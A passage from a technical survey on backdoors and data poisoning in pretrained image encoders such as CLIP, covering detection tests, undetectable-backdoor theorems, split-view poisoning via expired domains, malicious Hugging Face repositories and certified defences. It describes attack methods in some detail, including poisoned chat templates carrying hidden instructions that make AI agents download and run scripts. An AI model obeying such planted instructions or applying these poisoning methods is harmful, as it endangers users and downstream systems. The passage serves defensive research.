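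The researchers tested an attacker who knows the defence and can corrupt the trusted encoders. With four clean encoders, accuracy was 62.5% and the attack never succeeded. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone let the attack succeed 26% of the time and cut accuracy to 33%, while corrupting any one of the other three made little difference. Corrupting all four let the attack succeed every time. The developer therefore still needs a clean backbone. If DINOv2 is trustworthy and recognises road signs well enough, it is simpler to build the classifier on DINOv2.

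### How researchers obtain these figures

| Test | What the tester needs | Detection | False alarms | Hidden or informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Classifier, clean pictures | 0 of 3 (Jia and colleagues), 1 of 3 (Feng and colleagues) | 0 of 10 models | 1 of 10 models caught |
| MNTD, on encoders | 400 example encoders | 52% of verdicts right | Counted in that figure | No figure |
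| DECREE | Weights, clean pictures | High on 444 encoders | 0 of 10 models | 0 of 10 models caught |
| CLIP-Inspector | Weights, 1,000 pictures, list of classes | 47 of 50 verdicts right | At most 3 models | 5 of 5 CLIP models caught |
| DeDe | Encoder, clean pictures | AUROC 0.78 | 79% to 89% of pictures | Near random |
| Platonic defence | Encoder's output, clean pictures, trusted encoders | AUROC 0.94 | Depends on the threshold | 0% to 26% attack success with one of four trusted encoders corrupted |

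The same false-alarm rate is a bigger problem when scanning pictures than when scanning models. A publisher who scans one encoder can investigate a false alarm by hand. But if a car reads 10,000 signs, one of which carries a yellow square, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 500 false alarms, which would make the one real alarm hard to act on.

The fourth row is also unusual in having a good result against an attack designed to stay hidden. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, on defences against backdoors of all kinds. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Most of the tests used visible patches and mislabelled examples. Researchers almost never tested a defence against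 an attacker who knew about it, and they often reported too little about how it behaved without an attack, which is when false alarms occur.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own and found that results on easy datasets did not carry over to harder ones. They tested only ordinary classifiers, so their results don't show how much to adjust the figures reported for DECREE or the Platonic defence. The results are still a reason to treat a detection rate as applying only to the attacks that the researchers chose to test.

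### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better tests may come, so a developer might hope that detection is only a matter of time. For some attackers, a theorem rules this out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor as undetectable if every efficient test T satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[T(\text{clean}) = \text{alarm}] - \Pr[T(\text{backdoored}) = \text{alarm}]\big| \leq \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

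where λ is the length of a secret key and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of λ. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of λ. If a test flags 5% of clean models, it therefore flags practically 5% of backdoored ones as well, and its verdict carries no information.

Their most general construction works for any model, provided that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses a digital signature, which is also how a computer checks that a software update comes from its maker. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a hidden valid signature. If it finds one, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who found an input on which the original and altered models differ would have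 forged one. The construction assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security.

A tester who can read the weights might notice the added component, so this construction doesn't settle what happens when a developer downloads an encoder. The proof for that case covers a narrower class of models, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the layer on top is trained. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random weights. These look like ordinary random draws but contain a secret direction, and changing the input along that direction changes the model's answer. A tester who sees the architecture, every weight and all the training data still cannot detect the tampering. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, and for random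 networks with one hidden layer, it assumes the same of sparse PCA.

These models resemble a frozen encoder with a linear probe, because the flaw is in the lower layer and the upper layer is trained on honest data. But CLIP's weights come from long training, so the theorem does not settle whether somebody could hide a backdoor in them from every efficient test.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

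An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a developer can sometimes neutralise one by using what is known about the correct answers. Suppose that the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input. Then, for any r,

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

The developer picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The model never runs on x itself, which may carry a trigger. If r varies widely enough, each input looks random by itself, so a trigger in x is very unlikely to survive. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the difference is wrong at most about 2% of the time, and repeating the procedure with fresh values of r makes an error very unlikely.

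The method uses only the model's outputs, and its guarantee depends on the true labels, not on the model, which the attacker may have built. Road signs lack the structure the method needs. Adding a random picture to a photograph of a stop sign doesn't produce a photograph of anything, and there is no known formula for recovering "stop" from the model's outputs on such sums. For a developer who uses CLIP on photographs, the result so far proves only that detection and removal are separate problems.

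### What changes when the attacker only adds data

The undetectable constructions require an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training or can change the finished model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether someone who can only supply training examples could achieve a similar advantage. In the paper, the verifier V is the rule that decides whether an input triggers the backdoor, with V(x) = 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. An attack has cryptographic asymmetry if the attacker can install V but no efficient defender can reconstruct it, even from many inputs marked as triggered or not.

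Kaneko proves that this cannot happen when V enters training only through the labels of the examples. The attacker's sample S then consists of inputs x paired with V(x), and training on it yields a model that responds to triggers. Anyone can use that model as a test for triggers:

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x), \qquad \Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \leq \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

Here B indicates whether the backdoor fires, ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail, and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that set it off by mistake. A training run that installs the verifier V has therefore learned it. A defender with as many marked examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain the verifier with the same accuracy. If V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, as with a digital signature, poisoned labels cannot install it. Experiments on four language models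 with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this prediction. The attack's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when it was a key designed to be unlearnable.

The theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting or removing a backdoor. The defender also needs triggered examples to start from, and a developer who has just downloaded an encoder has none. After an accident at the junction, investigators might collect enough photographs of altered signs to train a filter that recognises the trigger.

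The theorem's definition also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work. Carlini and Terzis's caption attack seems to fit this definition, if a caption counts as a label. Attacks on pictures alone, such as CTRL, seem to fall outside it, because they have no labels and place the trigger only on pictures of the target class. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who uses a secret to optimise the poisoned pictures themselves.

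### Conclusions for each attacker

Against an attacker who holds the weights, a developer cannot rely on any test that only queries the model, because the signature construction defeats all such tests. Tests that read the weights have a better chance, since no proof rules out their success on trained encoders. DECREE can find the dense cluster that BadEncoder leaves, but an attacker can instead hide the backdoor before release, as Jin and colleagues did to defeat both DECREE and Neural Cleanse. Such an attacker can also run any published scanner on the encoder before publishing it.

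The value of a passing test result depends on which attacker the developer expects. Suppose one encoder in 100 contains a backdoor and a test wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If the test catches 90% of backdoors, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. If it catches only 20%, because the attacker prepared for the test, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 in 120. If the backdoor is undetectable, the chance stays at 1 in 100.

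An attacker who only adds data is in a weaker position, because they control neither the random numbers nor the weights and cannot run a scanner on the finished encoder before its release. Kaneko's theorem rules out signature-like triggers for attacks that work through labels, leaving triggers that ordinary training can learn, such as patches and faint patterns. Tests are therefore more likely to work here, but they are not guaranteed to. A trigger that is easy to learn from examples can still be hard to find without them, and the clusters may be looser than those that made DECREE's task easy, as they were in Carlini and Terzis's backdoored model.

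Targeted poisoning is even harder to detect because it has no trigger. If an attacker has moved the vector of one photograph of one stop sign, a search for a pattern that affects many pictures will not detect the change. Comparing the encoder with trusted ones could in principle catch that photograph when the camera takes it, but the experiments on the Platonic defence covered backdoors and adversarial noise, not this attack.

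## What has been observed in deployed datasets and published models

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the flaws they measured. Other studies have measured how exposed real datasets are to tampering, or have searched real datasets and models for signs of it. Measuring exposure doesn't show that anyone has tampered with a dataset, and a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out tampering that it didn't cover.

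### Pictures that change after somebody lists them

Most web-scale image datasets contain links to images rather than the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of about five billion web addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers made the list.

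When a dataset is published as a list of image addresses and captions, the picture at an address may change before someone downloads it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call an attack that exploits this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different pictures at the same address. The simplest method is to buy expired domains. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can take it over and put new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose which domains to buy. To make a model classify a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the attacker would look for addresses whose captions already mention speed limits and put the photograph there.

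In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale.

| Dataset (year of release) | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
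| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year by buying lapsed domains that had hosted the images. That share is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, and Carlini and Terzis's backdoor poisoned the same share of a much smaller dataset. Older datasets are easier to attack, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because collection had taken nearly a year and some of the early domains had lapsed.

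Buying domains helps the attacker only if people still download the pictures. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged every request for a year, starting in August 2022. Their servers answered each request for a picture with a "not found" message, so nobody received a poisoned file. Many requests came from search engines and other crawlers, so the researchers counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. Even with this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads over six months, any of which an attacker could have poisoned.

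"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a test of targeted poisoning on LAION-400M. The experiment selected captions whose pictures were hosted on domains that cost at most $1,000 in total, replaced those pictures in a local copy of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. With 1,000 pictures replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the zero-shot classifier gave the chosen photograph the attacker's label 60% of the time. This figure is rough because the test used only ten target classes. The result extends the evidence on small amounts of poison from 15 million pairs to 400 million, but only for targeted errors, not for backdoors.

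### Looking for real attacks on the lists

Carlini and colleagues then looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They searched for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed since the dataset's release. They had the original pictures for Conceptual Captions, and among its domains with more than ten pictures they found one that met both conditions. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

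LAION-400M was harder to check, because the original pictures no longer existed and only their CLIP vectors remained. By August 2022 about 183 million pictures had changed, across 4.2 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. Even if they had drawn 3,000 domains at random and found none malicious, up to about 0.1% of all the domains, or some 4,000, could still be malicious (at 95% confidence), and an attacker might need only a handful.

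### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of every dataset and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if a single bit of the file changes. A downloader can then discard any picture whose hash doesn't match. Six datasets now come with hashes, among them Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests in their logs. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

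Requiring pictures to match their hashes can exclude many that are harmless, which may discourage developers from doing it. Of the 3.3 million pictures originally in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, often harmlessly, for instance because a website had resized them. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that matches it. Hashes also don't protect against pictures that were already poisoned when the maintainers first listed them, which is the attack Carlini and Terzis considered.

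*Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by archiving the images themselves, which is easier when they are free of copyright. In 2024, the organisation behind LAION-5B reissued it as Re-LAION-5B, removing 2,236 links that matched lists of known illegal images, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). This check would not catch a poisoned photograph of a stop sign, because the photograph would not be on those lists.

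No recount of buyable domains with data from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, so the prices and shares above describe the web of 2022 and 2023. Some newer figures suggest that the conditions for the attack remain. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that 1.12 billion of the 1.39 billion addresses in DataComp-1B, another picture–caption list, were still valid. Only some dead links are on buyable domains. In Conceptual Captions, about 12% of the pictures had gone but only 1% were on expired domains. DataComp's larger collection, CommonPool, had half a million downloads in October 2024 alone, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), although people who download the list need not download the pictures. *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware* (Paganini, 2026) cites a count of about 65,000 expired domains that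 found new owners every day in the first half of 2026. Some of those owners are criminals who use the domains for scams and malware.

Text datasets can also be poisoned. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots for reuse, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot program would reach a given article. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a moderator reversed it minutes later. The researchers estimated from past editing records, without making any edits, that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) finds that attackers could also poison language models' training text through public comment sections, but that automated advertising is unlikely to work.

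### A backdoor that nobody planted

The nearest thing to a backdoor found in a published encoder came from a search for poisoned training data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, train a CLIP model on suspect data, run the same data through it in random batches of 2,048 pairs, and look for pictures whose vectors have no close neighbours. One of their scores for a picture q is

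$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

where k-dist is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour (k was 16) and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours of q. A score well above 1 means that q lies in a much emptier region than its neighbours do. If 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned, a batch contains 0.2 of them on average, so a picture with a trigger rarely has company and stands out. On a planted patch at this rate, the score ranked a poisoned picture above a clean one 99.9% of the time.

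They then applied a refined version of the score to Conceptual Captions without planting anything in it. They could fetch only 2.3 million of its pairs because the other links no longer worked. Many of the pictures that scored as most unusual were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". Others were near-copies of a picture of a birthday cake, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These 798 copies made up about 0.03% of the data and were more than twice as many as the 300 pairs that Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor.

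Huang and colleagues tested whether a model had learned the cake as a trigger. They started from one of the pictures and searched for a pattern that, pasted onto any other picture, would move its vector towards that caption. On their own model, the pattern they found worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test pictures. They repeated the search on a public model that the open-source project OpenCLIP had trained on the larger Conceptual 12M dataset, and found a pattern that worked on 98.9%.

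Such a search might find a strong pattern for any caption, so they ran it twice with an ordinary ImageNet class as the target. Those patterns worked on only 45% and 13% of pictures. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these two searches started from random noise and not from a picture. A pattern that still looks like a cake could also make a model without a backdoor answer "birthday cake". Training a second model without the 798 pictures would settle the matter. Until somebody does that, "unintentional backdoor" is a plausible but unproven explanation.

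If the reading is right, the finding matters even though nobody planted the pictures. Hundreds of copies of one picture with one caption got through the cleaning of a well-known dataset, and a public model seems to have learned a strong response to similar pictures, which is what a deliberate attacker would need. The case also shows a weakness in the clean-backbone assumption as researchers usually state it. As far as anyone knows, no attacker influenced the OpenCLIP model, so the assumption holds, but somebody who knows about the cake could still exploit the model. The test covered only zero-shot classification. A linear probe for road signs has no class for cakes, and how it would classify a stop sign with the pattern on it is unknown.

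### Tampered models on public hubs

Developers often download encoders from public hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. A tampered download can run malicious code on their computer or give answers the attacker chose. Almost all documented cases involve malicious code.

In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal information in text. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the repository, reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that it included a script that installed data-stealing malware on Windows machines. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers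 had probably inflated the number. Six more repositories used a similar script. Because the script caused the harm, the attackers did not need to alter a model.

Several groups have searched model hubs systematically. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a scanner that ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports what a smaller set of model files did when researchers loaded them. A Russian news article, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) ("Downloaded neural networks themselves offer to run a trojan"), covers a search by the security specialist Düzgün. *Canary* is an audit of language models in GGUF, a format people use to run models on their own computers. Its results are on its own website, and nobody seems to have checked them independently.

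| Search | What it covered | Malicious | Where the harm lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes* | 705,000 models, 176,000 datasets | 91 models, 9 dataset scripts | Code |
| *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study* | 12,973 model files | 14 files | Code, which in nine files opened a connection to an outside computer |
| Düzgün | 3.27 million repositories | 5 repositories | Hidden programs and hidden instructions |
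| *Canary* | 185,000 models | 24 chat templates | Hidden instructions |

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four more pieces of malware, one of which Hugging Face removed within two days.

Düzgün's cases come closest to a backdoor in a model's behaviour. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers added a Windows program to the end of a model file, in a part that the software running the model never reads. They also changed the chat template, the text that determines how a user's message reaches the model, adding an instruction to begin every answer with a certain command. A user who ran the command installed the program, which could steal passwords and record keystrokes. The attackers left the model's weights unchanged. In three other repositories, hidden instructions were meant to make AI agents download and run a script on their own.

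Anyone who opens a chat template can read such instructions. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* argues that they are hard to catch in practice because developers don't yet think to check templates. An image encoder has no chat template, so this method would not work on a road-sign classifier built on CLIP. The attacker would have to change the weights, which can't be read in the same way.

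Researchers have shown that weights which change a model's behaviour can also get onto a hub. For *Customization under Fire* (2026), they made small add-ons for image generators that inserted brands or bloody scenes into the pictures, and uploaded them to the sharing site Civitai to test its defences. They kept the add-ons private, so nobody else could download them.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of a confirmed malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used encoder.

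### How much the lack of cases tells a developer

Scanners catch malicious code because it has to do something detectable, such as opening a connection or starting a program. A backdoor in an encoder's weights has no visible effect in ordinary use, and when an input contains the trigger, the only symptom is a wrong label, which looks like an ordinary mistake. None of the searches in the table tested image encoders for triggers, so their counts are not evidence for or against the presence of such backdoors.

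Attackers' incentives are a better reason to think such backdoors are rare. The criminals found on hubs were mostly after passwords and cryptocurrency, which bring in money immediately. A poisoned encoder is useful to an attacker only if somebody builds a valuable classifier on it and the attacker can then show that classifier the trigger. This makes the attack unattractive to ordinary thieves, but perhaps less so to a patient attacker with a specific target, such as a face-recognition system at a border.

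These cases give some support to Wang and colleagues' argument for trusting encoders from OpenAI, Meta or Google, because none of them involved a model file that such a company had released. The fake Privacy Filter used OpenAI's name but came from a different account, so a developer who had checked the account would have avoided it. A genuine encoder could still have been pretrained on poisoned data. Huang and colleagues could look for the birthday cakes because Conceptual Captions is public, but outsiders cannot search CLIP's unpublished pairs. A developer who uses CLIP has to trust that OpenAI's cleaning would have caught a few hundred poisoned pairs. The only comparable evidence comes from a smaller public dataset, where cleaning missed 798 copies of a cake image.

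## Guarantees that do not assume a clean encoder

The developer with the stop-sign classifier cannot learn from public records or tests whether a downloaded encoder is clean, but some guarantees do not depend on knowing this. The developer can certify the camera's photographs with whatever encoder is in place, and a publisher can certify the pretraining. A developer who trusts no single publisher can also combine several encoders by vote, or ask for evidence of how an encoder was produced.

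### Adding noise to the photograph

A test-time certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every bounded change to the input, however the model was trained. Randomized smoothing, which Hong and colleagues adapted to training data, is in its original form a method of this kind. The developer makes many copies of a photograph x, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label:

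$$F(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_{\delta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(g(x+\delta)) = c\big]$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise, as in their method. If the winning class has at least a share p of the votes, the radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p), but it now limits the Euclidean norm of the change to the photograph. (The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.)

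The proof assumes nothing about g or h. The clouds of noisy copies around two similar photographs overlap so much that no function can give them very different shares of votes. The radius is therefore valid even if an attacker built the encoder. If a small trigger changes the majority label, the radius of the clean photograph must be smaller than the trigger, so a backdoor can shrink the radius but cannot make the proof false. This guarantee, which the developer lacked earlier, covers the photograph with a sticker on it, provided the sticker is small enough.

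The yellow square is too large a change for this certificate to cover. Suppose it covers 16 by 16 pixels and shifts each of its 768 colour values by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The norm of that change is 0.5 × √768, or about 13.9. The largest possible radius depends on the number of noisy copies, because a finite vote can't prove that p is exactly 1. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 unanimous votes give a radius of about 2.5σ and 100,000 give about 3.8σ. To reach 13.9 with 100,000 copies, the developer would need σ to be about 3.6, more than three times the difference between black and white. No classifier would recognise a sign under that much noise. With σ at 1, the developer would need about 10⁴⁴ copies.

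Researchers usually certify far smaller changes. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, test backdoor certificates against changes to the test image with norm 1 on handwritten digits and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The square's norm is about 28 times the CIFAR-10 figure.

Faint triggers do not always fit within the certified radius either. A pattern that shifts every colour value by 4 steps out of 255, the limit in CLIP-Inspector's search, has an L2 norm of 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 6.1 on a 224 by 224 colour picture, because the larger picture has about 150,000 values.

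### Patch certificates

A patch certificate uses the fact that a sticker covers only one part of the picture, so it holds for any change within a region of limited size. Randomized smoothing doesn't use this fact.

A simple version uses the same counting argument as Deep Partition Aggregation. It cuts a picture 32 pixels wide into vertical strips 4 pixels wide, one starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge, and classifies each strip separately, which gives 32 votes. A patch 10 pixels wide touches at most 13 strips, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most 26. If the lead is at least 27, no such patch can change the label. This holds even if the encoder contains a backdoor, because a strip without the trigger gives the same vote as before. But a lead of 27 requires at least 28 of the 32 votes, and few classifiers can recognise a road sign from a strip that narrow.

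PatchGuard, a published patch certificate, applies similar reasoning inside the network. It uses networks in which each feature depends on a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features, and it limits the corrupted features' effect when combining them with the rest. BadEncoder tests PatchGuard on classifiers for three tasks, all built on the altered CIFAR-10 encoder.

| Task | Trigger success without PatchGuard | Trigger success with PatchGuard | Certified accuracy |
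|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| House numbers | 99.1% | 59.9% | 0% |
| STL-10 | 99.7% | 46.5% | 0% |

PatchGuard blocked the trigger on roughly half of the pictures but could not prove the right label for any picture. The researchers suspect that the certificate is too pessimistic, since it allows a different patch on every test picture, whereas a backdoor uses the same one each time. They do not report how accurate the protected classifiers were on ordinary pictures, so the cause could also be that the classifiers were too weak to certify anything. The test is from 2021 and covers one certificate, so a newer one might do better.

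Each kind of certificate does not protect against the triggers that the other is designed for. A ripple across the whole picture, such as CTRL's, touches all 32 strips, so a patch certificate gives no protection against it.

Neither helps against targeted poisoning. An attacker who has moved the vector of one photograph of a stop sign doesn't need to change anything when the camera takes that photograph. The noisy copies would probably land near the same wrong vector, and the developer would get a certificate for "speed limit". Ruling this out requires a proof about the pretraining data.

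### Splitting the pretraining data

*10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (2021) advises users to take encoders from trusted sources, or to filter poisoned examples out of the pretraining data. Neither measure comes with a proof. To provide one, a publisher could extend Deep Partition Aggregation to pretraining by splitting the pretraining data into parts and pretraining one encoder on each. The developer would then build a classifier on every encoder and have the classifiers vote. Each pretraining example affects only one encoder, and therefore only one vote, so the predicted label is again stable under k changes to the data if it leads by at least 2k + 1 votes.

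The table applies this to CLIP's 400 million pairs in the best case, where all the voters agree. The attack sizes come from experiments by Carlini and his co-authors.

| Attack to withstand | Changes to the data | Encoders needed | Pairs per encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 3 added pairs | 3 | 7 | 57 million |
| Targeted, 15 added pairs | 15 | 31 | 13 million |
| Backdoor, 300 added pairs | 300 | 601 | 666,000 |
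| Targeted, 1,000 replaced pictures | 2,000 | 4,001 | 100,000 |

Training the 601 encoders would take about as much computation as training one on everything, since each pair is used by only one encoder, but each encoder would be much worse. The CLIP models that Bansal and colleagues pretrained on three million pairs had a zero-shot accuracy of 19% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's CLIP. The comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules differ, but each of the 601 encoders would train on only 666,000 pairs, less than a quarter as many as Bansal's models. Voting would recover some of the lost accuracy, but the developer would have to run all 601 encoders on every photograph.

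Splitting the data into ten parts looks more practical. Each encoder would train on 40 million pairs, and the guarantee would cover at most four changes. The split might also resist much larger attacks, though this would not be proven. If 300 pairs were poisoned, each part would contain about 30, and Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor using 75 poisoned pairs weakened once the dataset held two million pairs or more.

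The developer can divide the fine-tuning data in the same way, giving each voter its own encoder and its own share of labelled pictures. One change to either dataset then affects only one vote, so a single radius covers changes to both. The radius covers triggers only assuming that an encoder trained on clean data would ignore them. That assumption is more reasonable here than for a downloaded encoder, because the attacker can teach the encoder a trigger only through data that the certificate counts.

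### Covering the trigger and the training data together

Rose and Oprea do not assume a clean encoder. Their attacker may change the pictures and labels in up to m training examples, and the test picture as well, each within a stated limit, but may not insert or delete examples. The defender draws a random sample of k training examples, adds noise to them and to the test picture, trains a network on the noisy sample and records the label it gives the test picture. The defender repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority label.

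The proof limits how far the attacker can shift the vote shares. If s is the number of tampered examples that land in a sample, s follows a binomial distribution. With Gaussian noise of strength σ, Rose and Oprea bound the shift by

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \mathrm{Binom}\!\left(s;\, k, \tfrac{m}{n}\right)\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_f^2\, s + \varepsilon_{te}^2}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

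where n is the number of training examples, ε_f limits the change to each training picture and ε_te limits the change to the test picture. No class can gain or lose more than τ, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than 2τ. For CIFAR-10, take samples of 1,000 from 50,000 pictures, five tampered examples, and σ, ε_f and ε_te all at 0.5. Then τ is about 0.40 and the winner must lead by 79 percentage points. (This is the simplest version of the bound, and sharper ones require less.)

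With the yellow square, ε_te is 13.9 and τ is practically 1, so no lead is large enough. Large changes to the training pictures, even unlimited ones, are less of a problem because most samples contain few or none of the altered pictures. The test picture is in every vote, so noise is the only protection against changes to it, and the size gap remains.

Rose and Oprea's method did well on an easy task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s. It still certified over 45% of test images when the attacker could tamper with 2% of the training data, while an earlier certificate that adds noise but doesn't draw samples lost all its certified accuracy above 0.5%. Rose and Oprea trained small networks from random weights, 10,000 for the digits and 1,000 with 20 layers for CIFAR-10. The guarantee therefore does not depend on a pretrained encoder, but these networks are far smaller than any encoder a developer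 would download.

Sampling has a similar limit to splitting. To tolerate 300 replaced pairs out of 400 million, each network could learn from at most about 924,000 pairs, even if the votes were unanimous.

### Bounding every weight that training can reach

Voting and sampling change how the publisher trains. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, analyse a single ordinary training run instead. Their algorithm keeps two numbers for every weight, the lowest and the highest value that the weight could have if an attacker had tampered with the data. Both start at the initial value. At each training step, the algorithm finds limits Δ_L and Δ_U on the gradient, over every set of weights in the current ranges and every way of poisoning up to n examples in the batch. With learning rate α, the update is

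$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\,\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\,\Delta_L$$

Suppose a weight starts at 0.5, α is 0.1 and the gradient could lie anywhere between −1 and 2. After one step, the weight lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Because the weight is now uncertain too, the gradient limits at the next step are wider, say −1.5 to 2.5, and the weight's range becomes 0.05 to 0.75. At the end of training, the ranges contain the weights of every model that the attacker could have caused. The algorithm certifies a label if the winning class's lowest possible score over those ranges is above the highest possible score of every other class. If the attacker can add arbitrary examples, the trainer must also cap the size of each example's gradient, because otherwise one example could move a weight any distance.

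The proof covers both targeted poisoning and backdoors, and the developer ends up with one model. In the four experiments, the extra computation made each training step take 1.3 to 10 times as long. The ranges grow too quickly because the algorithm lets every weight take its worst value at the same time, which no real attack could achieve, and the limits loosen roughly exponentially with the depth of the network. Sosnin and colleagues kept the ranges useful by training for only one to three passes through the data, in batches of 6,000 to 60,000 examples. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, Deep Partition Aggregation did at least as well in every setting, although it needed 3,000 networks.

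Test-time changes lowered certified accuracy further. When the classifier sorted retinal scans into normal and abnormal, a shift of 0.009 in each pixel was enough to push certified accuracy below 50%, even if the attacker had not touched the training data.

The largest network they handled appears to be PilotNet, which predicts a steering angle from a picture of the road. It has convolutional layers of 24, 36, 48 and 64 filters, followed by three small dense layers. They pretrained it on five driving videos, then certified the fine-tuning of the dense layers on a sixth video whose labels an attacker might have changed. They assumed that the pretraining was clean, as they did in the experiment on retinal scans. The method therefore relies on a clean backbone at the scale where it comes closest to practical use. The models they certified from scratch were much smaller, such as a network with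 one layer of 50 neurons that predicts household electricity use.

The method of Sosnin and colleagues also does not directly cover contrastive pretraining. It assumes that each example has its own loss, so that poisoning n examples affects n gradients. CLIP's loss compares each pair with the rest of its batch, so one poisoned pair can change the gradients of all 32,768 pairs. Applying the method to CLIP would require a new way to limit that influence, even if the network's size were not a problem.

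### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to protect the people whose data a model learns from. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one example and any set B of possible outcomes,

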